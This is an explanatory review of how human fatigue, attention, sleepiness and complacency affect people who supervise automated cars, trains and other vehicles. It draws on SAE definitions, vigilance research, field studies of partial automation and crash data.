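# Human Performance Variability in Automated Transport: Fatigue, Health, Age and Surroundings in the Oversight of Automated Vehicles

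## The human role in automated transport and why performance varies

Automated transport means road vehicles, trains, aircraft and ships in which a machine does some or all of the steering, speed control and watching for hazards. Very little of it runs without people. Drivers sit at the wheel of cars that steer themselves, pilots watch autopilots, attendants ride on driverless trains, and control centre staff help vehicles that have stopped because their software cannot interpret the road ahead. Human factors researchers study how well people do these jobs, using psychology and engineering to fit equipment and procedures to human abilities and limits.

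Those abilities vary widely. A driver who takes the wheel within two seconds at 10 a.m. may need far longer at 4 a.m. the next day, and another driver may be slower at any hour. Designers of systems that rely on a person as backup need to know what the job demands and how slow the slowest responses are likely to be.

### The jobs that automation leaves to people

The SAE International standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016, provides most of the vocabulary for road vehicles. It defines six levels of driving automation. Level 0 is ordinary driving. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 (partial automation) it controls both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 (conditional automation) the system does the whole driving task within set conditions, but a person must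 take over on request. A Level 4 system can also bring the vehicle to a safe stop without human help, and a Level 5 system can do all this without being limited to set conditions. The level depends on the feature in use at that moment, so one person can be a driver on the slip road, a standby in a motorway traffic jam and a driver again at the exit.

A Level 2 driver has to monitor the system continuously. It recognises only some objects and events, so the driver has to spot the rest, judge whether the car is responding properly and correct it if not. The driver may have to do this without warning. At 110 km/h a car covers about 30 metres every second, so if the system loses the lane markings on a bend, the driver may have only a second or two to react. The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, which covers these features, leaves responsibility with the driver throughout. The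 UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies, found that drivers had a limited understanding of their responsibilities and often overestimated what the system could handle.

A Level 3 user has a different duty, which SAE International (2021) calls being "receptive" and compares to noticing a fire alarm without having watched it. The user may read or watch a film, but must notice a takeover request (the signal to resume control), decide whether to drive on or stop, and then do it. The duty also covers obvious faults that trigger no request, such as a burst tyre that drags the car to one side, but not a mirror glass falling out, which doesn't affect the driving.

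A Level 3 system keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after it requests that the user take over. SAE International gives no exact figure and requires only that the user have enough time to respond appropriately. How much time is enough depends on the user, so the designer still has to determine it. Some Level 3 systems can stop the car without the user's help when, for instance, there is a clear hard shoulder, but Level 3 does not guarantee this. Level 4 does, so its user counts as a passenger and may sleep.

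All of these roles are defined by what a person must do for the vehicle to operate as designed. Under SAE's definitions, a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, however badly he or she performs the role. An assessor can therefore use a vehicle's level to identify what the human is required to do, but not to determine whether he or she does it.

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, the rules separate features that need a fallback user from those that do not, and require the system to verify that any such user is ready before handing over control. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, warned in *First UN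 Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* against underestimating the demands on people who supervise these systems.

Remote operators, who work outside the vehicle, do at least two jobs. A remote driver steers and brakes in real time over a data link. A remote assistant responds to requests from the vehicle while it goes on driving itself. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane, and the assistant looks through its cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium, also describes remote assistance as guidance without direct control. Someone who never touches a steering control but watches a screen, ready to press a stop button, is harder to classify. BSI (2023), the British standards body, classes monitoring with a view to immediate, safety-critical intervention as remote driving and excludes any such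 intervention from remote assistance. The distinction matters for staffing because a person who must intervene within seconds can't sensibly watch a dozen vehicles, whereas someone who responds to requests from stationary vehicles perhaps can.

Rail has its own scale, the grades of automation. At Grade 2 the train runs and stops itself while a driver in the cab watches the line and deals with disruptions. At Grade 3 there is no driver in the cab but an attendant rides on board, and at Grade 4 the train needs no staff on board. A train at 160 km/h that brakes at one metre per second squared takes about 44 seconds and nearly a kilometre to stop, so by the time a driver sees an obstruction it is often too late to avoid it. Braking early still reduces the damage, but much of the crew's value lies in slower work, such as fixing a door fault or leading passengers out of a tunnel. Pilots cannot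 pull over, and ships' officers need minutes to stop a large ship.

The table sets the jobs side by side. Its times are orders of magnitude, and a particular route, vehicle or failure can shorten them.

| Job | Must notice | Must decide | Must do | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 driver | Hazards and system errors, without a prompt | Whether the system is coping | Steer or brake at once | About a second to several seconds |
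| Level 3 fallback user | A takeover request or an obvious fault | Drive on or stop | Resume full control | Several seconds or more |
| Remote driver | Hazards, through cameras and with a delay | How to drive | Steer and brake over the link | Seconds or less |
| Remote assistant | A vehicle's call for help and its cause | What the vehicle may safely do | Send advice or a new path | Tens of seconds to minutes |
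| Train driver or attendant | Obstructions, faults, passengers in trouble | Stop, continue or evacuate | Brake, reset equipment, guide people | Seconds to brake, minutes for the rest |
| Flight crew | Autopilot disconnection, odd instrument readings | What has failed, and where to land | Stabilise by hand, then work through the fault | Seconds to stabilise, minutes to diagnose |
| Ship's watch officer | Converging traffic, drift off course, alarms | Whether to turn or slow | Change course or speed, call for help | Minutes, less in narrow channels |

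### Four sources of variation

Performance in any of these jobs varies for four broad reasons. People differ in age, eyesight, experience, health and training. The same person's performance also changes over hours and days with sleep, illness, medicines, alcohol and the time of day. Surroundings affect performance too, through darkness, glare, rain, heat, noise and the motion of the vehicle. Finally, the automation affects the people who use it by leaving them with little to do for long stretches, making other activities tempting and building trust that may or may not be deserved.

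*Driver Situation Awareness for Regaining Control from Conditionally Automated Vehicles* (2025), a systematic review of 34 studies, uses a different classification. It found 23 factors that influence how well drivers understand the traffic around them at a takeover, and sorted them into four clusters: the task and system, the situation, the individual, and whatever the driver was doing instead of driving. Having a separate cluster for non-driving tasks is useful for a Level 3 car. But designers need to split the individual cluster in two, because lasting differences between people and temporary changes within one person have different remedies. An employer can select or train people to deal with lasting differences. Selection does little to prevent a well-chosen operator from getting sleepy at four in the morning, and shift patterns and rest breaks help more with that.

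Average takeover times can hide most of the variation in performance. Suppose two groups of 100 people each get one takeover request per person, and any response slower than 6 seconds ends in a crash. In group A, everyone responds in 3 seconds. In group B, 90 people respond in 2.5 seconds and 10 people in 7.5 seconds. The mean for group B is (90 × 2.5 + 10 × 7.5) ÷ 100 = 3 seconds, the same as for group A. Group A has no crashes and group B has ten, even though 90% of group B responded faster than anyone in group A. A study that reported only the means would find no difference between the groups. Real takeover times are spread more smoothly, usually with a long tail of slow responses, and the system's safety depends on that tail.

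The ten late responses in the example could come from ten people who are always slow, or from a hundred people who are each slow one time in ten. A test with one request per person can't distinguish between these cases. Only repeated tests of the same people, at different hours and in different states, can show whether slow responses depend on the driver or the circumstances.

### Attention, arousal, workload, fatigue and sleepiness

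Attention is selecting some information to process at the expense of the rest. Arousal is the general level of activation of body and mind, from deep sleep to panic, and people tend to perform best somewhere in between. Workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that a task uses. Too little workload can be as harmful as too much. *Automation and Human Factors*, guidance from the World Road Association (PIARC), advises designers not to automate so much that the user becomes bored, and to give the user something to think about at all times.

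Situation awareness means knowing what is around the vehicle, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A driver who sees a lorry ahead has only the first part; full situation awareness also means realising that the lorry is slowing and expecting the car behind it to pull out. High arousal does not guarantee situation awareness, since someone absorbed in a film on a Level 3 journey may be wide awake and have no idea what is in the next lane. PIARC's advice about having something to think about is therefore only a partial answer unless that something is the road. Consistent with this, the Department for Transport review found that drivers had lower attention and situation awareness when using Level 2 systems than when driving manually, while the findings on workload were mixed.

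The terms "fatigue" and "sleepiness" cause the most confusion. Fatigue is a decline in the capacity or willingness to continue a task, brought on by doing it. Passive fatigue comes from monotonous monitoring with little to do, rather than from overwork or lack of sleep. Sleepiness is the drive to fall asleep, and depends mainly on time awake, sleep debt and time of day. A lively conversation may make a bored but well-rested driver more alert, but it will do little for one who has been awake for twenty hours. Studies use the two words inconsistently, and some write "drowsiness" for sleepiness or "fatigue" for both. It is safest to judge which state a study examined by what the researchers did, such as keeping participants awake all night or putting them in a dull simulator for an hour.

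### How researchers measure performance

Reaction time is the interval between a signal and the first response. A rested adult takes roughly a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on. A person needs much longer to take over a car, because they have to look up, put down anything they are holding, work out what is wrong and choose an action. Takeover time includes all these steps and is measured from the request to the first deliberate steering or braking input.

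The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale is the usual questionnaire for sleepiness. People rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (very sleepy and fighting sleep). The scale is quick and cheap to use, but it depends on honest and accurate self-judgement, and being asked may briefly rouse the person.

The psychomotor vigilance test measures reaction time instead of relying on self-report. In the standard ten-minute version, the participant presses a button each time a counter appears on a screen, at irregular intervals of a few seconds. Researchers count lapses, usually defined as responses slower than half a second, because sleep loss shows up more clearly in occasional long delays than in general slowing. The test is limited in this field because nobody can take it while supervising a vehicle. It measures a person's state at the start or end of a shift, using a simple task that requires no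 understanding of traffic.

Glance behaviour provides some of the missing information about attention. Without interrupting the task, cameras or eye trackers record where people look, how often they check the road and how long they look away. But people can look at the road without paying attention to it.

Takeover quality describes how well the driver handles the vehicle after taking control. Typical indicators are the hardest braking, the sharpest sideways acceleration, departures from the lane and the smallest time to collision (the time left before impact if both vehicles hold their course and speed). A fast takeover can still be a bad one. A startled driver who wrenches the wheel after one second may hit the barrier, while someone who takes three seconds to look first may change lanes without trouble. A test that measures only takeover time would rank the startled driver higher.

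### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of how automation affects the people who supervise it, predates the automated cars now on sale by decades. It deals mainly with industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that designers often regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can, leaving the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are the rare, hard cases, and automation also takes away the routine work that used to keep the operator competent.

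Her account begins with manual skill, including the judgement of how much to correct and when, which deteriorates without use. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long spell of monitoring, a former expert may control the plant like a novice, waiting to see the effect of each action and unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or a clumsy correction. Something is likely to be wrong when the operator takes over, so the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

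Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often and do not retain classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. Operators also need a picture of what the process is currently doing, and this takes time to build. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do so. An operator who has to act immediately has very little information to use.

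Watching the automation is also difficult. People cannot pay effective visual attention to something that rarely changes for more than about half an hour, an effect now called the vigilance decrement. A control system can also hide a failure by compensating for it until it no longer can. For example, a car that automatically corrects its steering as a tyre softens would conceal the pull that a driver would have felt through the wheel. "Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) concludes that automatic systems should fail obviously.

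Bainbridge argued from earlier studies and industrial experience but did not measure how quickly skill disappears, and the argument needs adjusting for private cars. Most people with a Level 2 or Level 3 car still drive by hand on every trip, at least as far as the motorway, so their steering probably decays more slowly than that of an operator who only monitors. For now, their bigger problem is likely to be losing track of the current situation, which can happen within minutes. However, motorists don't get the regular simulator training that airlines give their pilots. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, might need the greatest investment in training.

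Her remedies depend on the time available. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. Where several minutes are available, a person can work out what is happening and act. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For somewhat slower failures, well-drilled manual responses can "buy time" if operators practise them often on a realistic simulator. A Level 3 car that gives its driver several seconds to take over is uncomfortably close to the cases that need an automatic response, and the driver has probably never practised taking over.

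## How attention changes when a person supervises automation

In the 1940s, psychologists began measuring how well people watch for rare events, starting with Norman Mackworth's studies of radar operators looking for faint signals. In his clock test, a pointer moved round a blank dial in small regular steps and occasionally jumped twice as far. Participants only had to report the double jumps. They started well but missed more jumps as the session went on.

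Most of this vigilance decrement occurs in the first 15 minutes of a watching task, and performance levels off over the next 30 to 90 minutes, according to *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), a review of 20 articles on partially automated driving. A five-minute test drive would therefore overestimate a supervisor's attention, and a rest break every two hours comes too late to prevent the drop.

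Attention is more likely to decline when the task is undemanding and events are rare, and both are true of automated motorway driving. McWilliams and Ward cite an on-road analysis in which drivers of a more advanced system had to act only once every 150 to 250 miles, or every two and a half to four hours at 100 km/h.

### Complacency

Mackworth's participants watched the dial without help, but someone who supervises automation works with a system that is nearly always right, and this changes how much they check. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people handled the steering and fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automated system watched the engine gauges. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low for others. Those with constant reliability missed far more of the automation's failures. People caught nearly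 all the failures when watching the gauges was their only job.

Researchers call this automation complacency, meaning that a person who is confident in the system pays less attention to it. The resulting behaviour, overreliance, is trusting the system in situations it can't handle. The experiment suggests that complacency arises only when the automation is consistent and the person has a competing task. That is worrying for cars because drivers carry phones, which can provide such a task. But the laboratory automation failed far more often than a car's does, so the experiment's miss rates don't transfer to the road.

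### Four explanations and the remedies they imply

One explanation for poor monitoring is that sustained watching uses up mental resources faster than they recover, leading to passive fatigue. If so, attention should worsen the longer a person supervises, and the remedy is to shorten each spell of supervision by rotating staff or alternating with manual driving.

If underload is the explanation, attention should fall within minutes, before anyone is tired. Young and Stanton proposed that attentional capacity temporarily shrinks to fit an easy task, while other psychologists think people put less effort into it. In either case, breaks would achieve little, and the designer should leave the driver with part of the job, such as steering.

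A bored driver's mind may also wander. This is particularly hard for camera-based monitoring to detect because the driver's eyes can stay on the road throughout. To detect it, the designer would need to have the system occasionally ask the driver for a response that depends on having understood the traffic.

The last possibility is that drivers are being fairly rational. If the car needs help once every 200 miles, then at 100 km/h the chance that it needs help in any given minute is about 1 in 190. Make the automation ten times more reliable and the chance falls to about 1 in 1,900, while watching remains just as tedious. A crash is so harmful that watching may still be worthwhile, but drivers who have only seen the system succeed will probably underestimate the risk. If so, rest and stimulation won't help much. The designer has to change the consequences (for example, by locking out drivers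 who look away), give drivers a more accurate picture of when the system fails, or stop depending on them to handle rare failures.

Existing studies don't show whether passive fatigue or mind-wandering is the right explanation. Eleven of the 20 articles that McWilliams and Ward reviewed mention one or both, and researchers have attributed the same slow responses and long blinks to each. Heart rate may help to separate them. In other settings it tends to rise when people's minds wander, but it fell in several studies of partial automation, which points towards passive fatigue. The two may also occur together, so a designer who addresses only one may miss some or all of the problem.

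### What driving experiments have found

Many experiments that compare automated with manual driving show slower reactions under automation. One simulator study in the review had 168 participants. When a parked van suddenly pulled out, those supervising automation responded later than those driving. In another study, 22 people drove on a real highway for an hour and pressed a button whenever they felt a small vibration. They were slower with the automation on, and slower still in the second half of the automated drive.

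Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017), in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, looked for effects of automation that appear too early to be caused by fatigue. Twenty young adults did six simulated drives of about five minutes each, three manual and three automated, in mixed order. As they drove, they heard a tone every second and pressed a button for the high-pitched ones, a fifth of the total. Scalp electrodes recorded the P3, a brain response that occurs about a third of a second after a tone and tends to be larger when a person gives the tone more attention. The P3 was smaller during automated driving, which fits the underload account. It also shrank over the session, so fatigue probably contributed separately. Participants still responded correctly to over 98% of the tones in every condition, and their response times did not differ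 between manual and automated driving.

A longer experiment found a similar mismatch between signs of fatigue and performance. In *Mind the road*, Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025) had 28 people do two one-hour night drives in a simulator, one steering by hand and one supervising automation. Participants wore a standard electrode cap and sensors around the ear. Brain activity associated with fatigue was stronger under automation and increased over the hour in both drives. A measure of eye closure roughly doubled during the automated drive and ended about three times as high as in manual driving. But when participants had to spot parked cars sticking out into the lane, they were right about 99% of the time in both drives. With automation on, they responded slightly faster for the first 20 minutes and then slowed to the manual level, although no single ten-minute comparison was statistically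 significant.

In an earlier experiment with a similar parked-car task, Greenlee and colleagues did find a decrement. Over 40 minutes, people supervising automation became worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones and raised more false alarms, while manual drivers did not change on either measure. The most likely reason for the different results is that Greenlee's task was harder. In one of Greenlee's studies, each car was visible for only 200 milliseconds, whereas Scanlon and colleagues showed it for 3.5 seconds, long enough for a drowsy person to notice. Scanlon's participants also saw a new car every four to six seconds and about a hundred badly parked ones in an hour, which may have kept them alert.

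Other null results have similar explanations. McWilliams and Ward describe a study of 30 people that found no significant difference in responses between manual and automated driving, but it included only two emergencies per drive, too few to detect a modest effect. Responses also show no consistent slowing in tasks where drivers hear two kinds of tone and must respond to only one, perhaps because these tasks give an underloaded driver something to do.

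Together, these experiments make it likely that supervision lowers alertness, sometimes within minutes. They are much weaker evidence of how often a driver will miss a real hazard. A tired supervisor may still respond to a large, obvious obstacle but miss a brief or ambiguous one, and nobody has worked out how to predict the number of missed hazards from a change in brain activity.

Drivers supervising automation shift some of their attention from the driving task to other parts of the scene. Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, put logos on billboards beside a simulated highway and gave 27 people a surprise memory test afterwards. Participants were more likely to look at the billboards, and to recognise them later, when the automation was on. They evidently had attention to spare, which is hard to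 reconcile with simple exhaustion after ten minutes.

### Glances and other tasks on real roads

Drivers also watch the road less with partial automation outside the laboratory. Jalal Eddine and colleagues cite a study by Morando and colleagues in which drivers looked at the road 76% of the time when driving manually and 64% of the time with partial automation, so the time they spent looking elsewhere rose by half, from 24% to 36%.

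A single session can't show how drivers behave once the novelty wears off. For *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) lent 2017 Volvo S90s to 29 Boston-area commuters for four weeks. The team came from MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires the driver to keep hold of the wheel. Analysts coded video of motorway-type driving for every moment in which the driver was handling a phone, using the car's controls, eating, grooming or doing something similar. The figures below, from the 2024 manuscript *Rinse and repeat*, give the percentage of driving time spent on these activities.

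| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 18.8 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 31.8 | 18.7 | 33.7 |

Drivers in groups A and B were more careful with Pilot Assist than without it for the first two weeks, but then became at least three times as distracted while using it. Drivers in group C were distracted about a third of the time from the start.

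Group C differed in several ways. Its cars had newer software, which kept the automated steering engaged more continuously and gave stronger warnings to hold the wheel. Volvo told the researchers that it had intended the updates to improve drivers' experience and keep them involved, by letting them steer more before the automated steering cut out. A researcher also demonstrated the system to group C and emphasised its benefits, whereas the training for groups A and B had focused on its limits. Finally, group C used Pilot Assist for 18 hours in the first two weeks, compared with 1.6 and 2.4 hours for the other groups. The study can't isolate the effect of any one of these differences, but the difference in hours suggests that complacency depends more on hours of trouble-free use than on weeks of ownership, and the published paper favours heavy exposure as an explanation.

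The evidence for the rise in groups A and B is weaker than the table suggests. In the second fortnight they used Pilot Assist on these roads for 1.0 and 0.6 hours respectively, so the increase is based on about 20 minutes of distracted driving across both groups. An earlier IIHS paper had also analysed a version of group A's data, so this is not a new sample. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reported that those drivers were more than twice as likely to seem disengaged after a month. The result for group C is stronger evidence because it is based on nearly 26 hours of Pilot Assist use.

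Some of the change may have little to do with automation. The AAA Foundation (2023), a US road safety charity, spent six to eight weeks following drivers who were new to partial automation. The drivers took on more secondary tasks as they got used to the car, but the increase did not depend on whether the automation was on, and the Foundation concluded that overreliance might not be the direct cause. Groups A and C in the Volvo study also became more distracted when driving by hand, which fits with people relaxing in a borrowed car and forgetting the cameras. But the AAA drivers also triggered more system warnings over time, which suggests they were monitoring the automation less closely. *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior*, a summary of the research, reports that the drivers initially paid more attention to their surroundings with automation than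 without, and that on the simpler highway this attention had fallen significantly by the end of the study.

Drivers choose where to use automation, which complicates all these comparisons. The AAA drivers used it for more than 70% of their driving, but less often in demanding conditions. Their automated driving was therefore easier on average, and some of them would have picked up a phone on those stretches even without automation.

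Drivers also learn what a system will let them do. In a second IIHS study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove with Tesla's Autopilot for a month. IIHS titled its account of both studies *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. Reuters' *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024) also reported that some drivers easily got round the rules meant to limit distraction. The Department for Transport's 2026 review still called for long-term studies of everyday driving, and warned against applying findings on existing Level 2 systems too readily to newer ones that start manoeuvres by themselves.

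### Crash rates with and without partial automation

If supervisors pay less attention but the automation makes up for it, crash rates should still fall. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system*, tested this with police-reported crashes from 17 US states between 2013 and 2022. She compared Nissan Rogues and BMWs that had partial automation with similar vehicles that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. She looked at rear-end and lane-departure crashes on motorway-type roads because partial automation was most likely to prevent those.

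Nissan Rogues with the ProPILOT Assist system had fewer rear-end crashes than other Rogues, but probably because of something else about the cars or their owners. IIHS (2024), in its account of the research, reports that Rogues with ProPILOT had 62% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features. Rogues with only forward collision warning and automatic braking had 49% fewer, so the ProPILOT cars' crash rate was about a quarter lower than theirs (0.38/0.51). But Cicchino found the same advantage on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom use the system and its steering works only behind another vehicle. Headlights are one possible explanation, since the ProPILOT cars were more likely to have better ones and the differences were greatest in the dark.

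BMW's system did not significantly reduce lane-departure crashes. Cicchino left out BMW's rear-end crashes because the cars with partial automation also had better emergency braking. She found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes and concluded that buyers should regard it as a convenience.

Some carmakers present these systems as safety technology. Tesla publishes crash rates that favour Autopilot, but when Goodall adjusted the figures for the amount of motorway driving, the gap between driving with and without Autopilot was smaller than reported. The evidence for General Motors' Super Cruise is somewhat better. In a field study, Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with the system on than when driving manually in similar conditions, but a separate comparison found no meaningful difference in crash risk between GM vehicles with and without Super Cruise.

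Cicchino's comparison covered vehicles from model years 2013 to 2019, and IIHS accepts that newer systems may work better. The records show which cars had the system but not whether it was on when they crashed. If drivers used it for a quarter of their motorway miles and it prevented 20% of the relevant crashes while on, the reduction across all motorway miles would be only 5%, which is easy to miss. An increase in risk of the same size would be just as hard to detect, so the study doesn't show that partial automation is harmless. US investigators have found that inattention played a major part in several fatal crashes with partial automation, and have since examined crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, but individual cases can't establish how often such crashes happen.

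### Putting a number on a supervisor's attention

Since crash records can't supply the figure, a designer has to estimate it from behaviour. Suppose a hazard that the automation can't handle appears at a random moment. The chance that the driver fails to respond in time is roughly

P = d × u + (1 − d) × m

where d is the share of time the driver spends on something else, u is the chance that a busy driver fails to look up and act in time, and m is the chance that a driver who isn't busy misses the hazard anyway.

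The Volvo study provides values for d. The easy hazards in the simulator study by Scanlon and colleagues suggest that m is about 1%. No study here measured u, so 50% is used as a placeholder. With these values, group A in its first fortnight (d = 0.057) would fail to respond to about 4% of hazards. The same drivers two weeks later (d = 0.188) would miss about 10%, and group C (d = 0.337) nearly 18%. An assessor who tested only newcomers would therefore underestimate the failure rate by a factor of between two and five.

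If hazards are less obvious and m is 20%, even group A's cautious beginners would fail to respond to about 22% of them, and group C to 30%. Most of the beginners' failures would then occur while they appeared to be watching the road, so a ban on phones would not prevent those failures.

The value of u needs particular care because averages are misleading here too. Group C's distracted episodes with Pilot Assist lasted 17.7 seconds on average in the second fortnight, but the standard deviation was 52.8 seconds, so a few went on for minutes. A random hazard is more likely to fall within a long episode than a short one. When a hazard appears during an episode, the average time left is about 88 seconds (the mean squared plus the standard deviation squared, divided by twice the mean). Drivers glance up while holding a phone or a sandwich, so they are not looking away for all of that time. But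 a hazard that needs a response within five seconds will usually arrive well before they have finished, and the outcome then depends on a chance glance or an effective warning.

Real hazards are not random, and drivers may look up more as traffic builds. The estimate is therefore a starting point for a trial with the actual system that lasts until people have stopped being careful. Train drivers and remote operators need separate measurements, because these values for d come from 29 commuters in borrowed Volvos.

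## Fatigue, sleepiness and time of day

The Volvo study averaged its results over four weeks of ordinary trips. Any of those drivers would probably do worse after a bad night's sleep or after an hour on an empty motorway. A designer needs to know which is the problem, because a remedy for one may do little for the other.

### Passive fatigue, active fatigue and sleepiness

Active fatigue, unlike passive fatigue, comes from having too much to do. A remote assistant who has answered calls from stranded vehicles for three hours without a break probably has active fatigue, while a driver who has watched an empty road for that long probably has passive fatigue. Both kinds can develop in people who have slept well, whereas sleepiness can be present before the journey starts.

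| State | Usual cause | Clue | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive fatigue | Monotonous monitoring | Lifts when the task becomes interesting | A more engaging task or a spell of manual driving |
| Active fatigue | Sustained high workload | Grows with the amount of work done | Less work, or a rest |
| Sleepiness | Long time awake, short sleep, night hours | Returns soon after any excitement has passed | Sleep |

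The wrong remedy can do harm. A quiz would add to the workload of an exhausted remote assistant, and it might keep a sleepy driver awake just long enough to skip a rest stop.

Passive, active and sleep-related fatigue often occur together. In *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, Chong and Baldwin (2021) attribute passive fatigue to a brain system that lowers arousal when a task offers little reward for the effort. They suggest active fatigue comes from changes that build up in the connections between brain cells during prolonged use. Monitoring automation could plausibly cause both, since it is dull but takes sustained effort.

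### Time awake and the body clock

In 1982 the sleep researcher Alexander Borbély proposed the two-process model, which is still the standard account of sleepiness. One process is sleep pressure, which builds while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The other is the body clock, which promotes wakefulness during the day and sleep at night, whether or not the person has slept.

On a scale from 0 to 1, sleep pressure after t hours awake is roughly

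S = 1 − (1 − S₀) × e^(−t/18)

where S₀ is the pressure on waking, about 0.08 for someone who regularly sleeps eight hours. In a simple version of the model, the clock subtracts about 0.1 from sleepiness in the late afternoon and adds about 0.1 at around 4 a.m.

If a driver gets up at 8 a.m., sleep pressure at 4 p.m., after eight hours awake, is 0.41, and the body clock lowers sleepiness to 0.31. At 4 a.m., after 20 hours awake, sleep pressure is 0.70 and the body clock raises sleepiness to 0.80. Time awake accounts for 0.29 of the 0.49 difference in sleepiness, and the body clock for 0.20. These numbers are an index, so they don't mean that the driver will react two and a half times as slowly at 4 a.m.

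If the driver had slept through the day and got up at 9 p.m., sleep pressure at 4 a.m. would be only 0.38 and sleepiness 0.48. Sleeping beforehand removes about two-thirds of the difference between the two drives, and the rest is due to the time of day. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because people usually sleep less well during the day.

In the model, if the driver stays up until 4 p.m. the next day, sleep pressure reaches 0.84, but the body clock brings sleepiness down to 0.74. The driver may therefore feel better than at 4 a.m. despite not having slept, and this false recovery is dangerous. The simple model leaves out the early-afternoon dip that many people notice, and it underestimates the effect of several short nights in a row.

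### How alertness falls during an automated drive

Even rested people lose alertness under automation. In *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2021), 48 young drivers spent an hour in a simulator between 9 and 11 a.m. after a full night's sleep. They were split into four equal groups, which either drove by hand or supervised automation, on either a monotonous highway or a more varied route. About once a minute, they had to brake when a picture appeared at the side of the road. Scalp electrodes recorded alpha power, the strength of a brain rhythm, which tends to increase as people become less alert.

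In a study by Zhang and colleagues, between 30 and 40 minutes into the drive, people supervising automation took 1.77 seconds to brake, compared with 1.41 seconds for people driving manually. They failed to respond within two seconds 19% of the time, compared with 7% for manual drivers. On the monotonous road, they also had higher EEG alpha power than manual drivers. The researchers concluded that passive fatigue sets in at about 40 minutes, but the differences between the groups disappeared between 40 and 50 minutes and returned in the last ten minutes.

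Several things could explain the gap. Each group had only 12 people, and everyone pulled over every ten minutes to fill in a questionnaire, which may have refreshed them. Fatigue may also fluctuate. *Merging psychology and technology* (Coyne, 2025), a doctoral thesis on conditional automation, found that it progressed through a series of peaks with brief recoveries. The alpha result needs repeating because the paper gives identical test statistics for all six ten-minute periods, including those in which it reports no difference. Earlier studies that Zhang and colleagues cite put the onset of fatigue at 42 minutes based on eye movements, and at 15 to 35 minutes based on facial expressions. Designing for 40 minutes of full alertness is therefore optimistic.

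*The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue, physiological activity* (Coyne, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared manual driving in a simulator with two kinds of automated drive. In one, participants did an N-back task, comparing each item in a sequence with one shown a few steps earlier. In the other, they had nothing else to do for 50 minutes. Participants reported significantly more fatigue after the 50 minutes without a task than in either of the other conditions. Their heart rate fell and varied more from beat to beat, they blinked more often, and a faster brain rhythm associated with alertness weakened. Four-fifths had signs of sleepiness, and almost half had to make an effort to stay awake.

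Coyne and colleagues distinguish fatigue from drowsiness, so it is surprising that a test of fatigue produced so much sleepiness. One explanation is that many participants were already short of sleep and that manual driving had masked the effects.

Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, studied 59 people who kept to their usual sleep of about six hours a night. Each did two simulated drives of about 48 minutes, one by hand and one supervising automation with their hands on the wheel. The NASA-led team counted slow rolling eye movements, which mark the transition from waking to sleep. In the first group of 19 people, these averaged 14.5 in the automated drive and 5.0 in the manual one. In a second group, which repeated the experiment, they averaged 6.9 and 0.8. Participants also rated themselves sleepier after supervising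 than after driving by hand, and had more than twice as many lapses on a vigilance test straight afterwards.

The effect of sleep history fits this explanation. In the second group, people who habitually slept less had more of these eye movements when supervising but not when driving by hand. The first group showed a similar but non-significant pattern. Automation removed the activity that had been keeping these people awake, though it may not have caused their need for sleep. A more interesting task would mask their sleepiness again without reducing that need.

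### Why tired drivers often take over just as fast

In *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving*, Pan, Logan and colleagues reviewed 29 experiments and found that drowsiness tended to increase with the length of the automated drive and with the level of automation. Some studies find that tired or drowsy drivers take over more slowly, but in many experiments drivers become measurably more tired without taking over more slowly.

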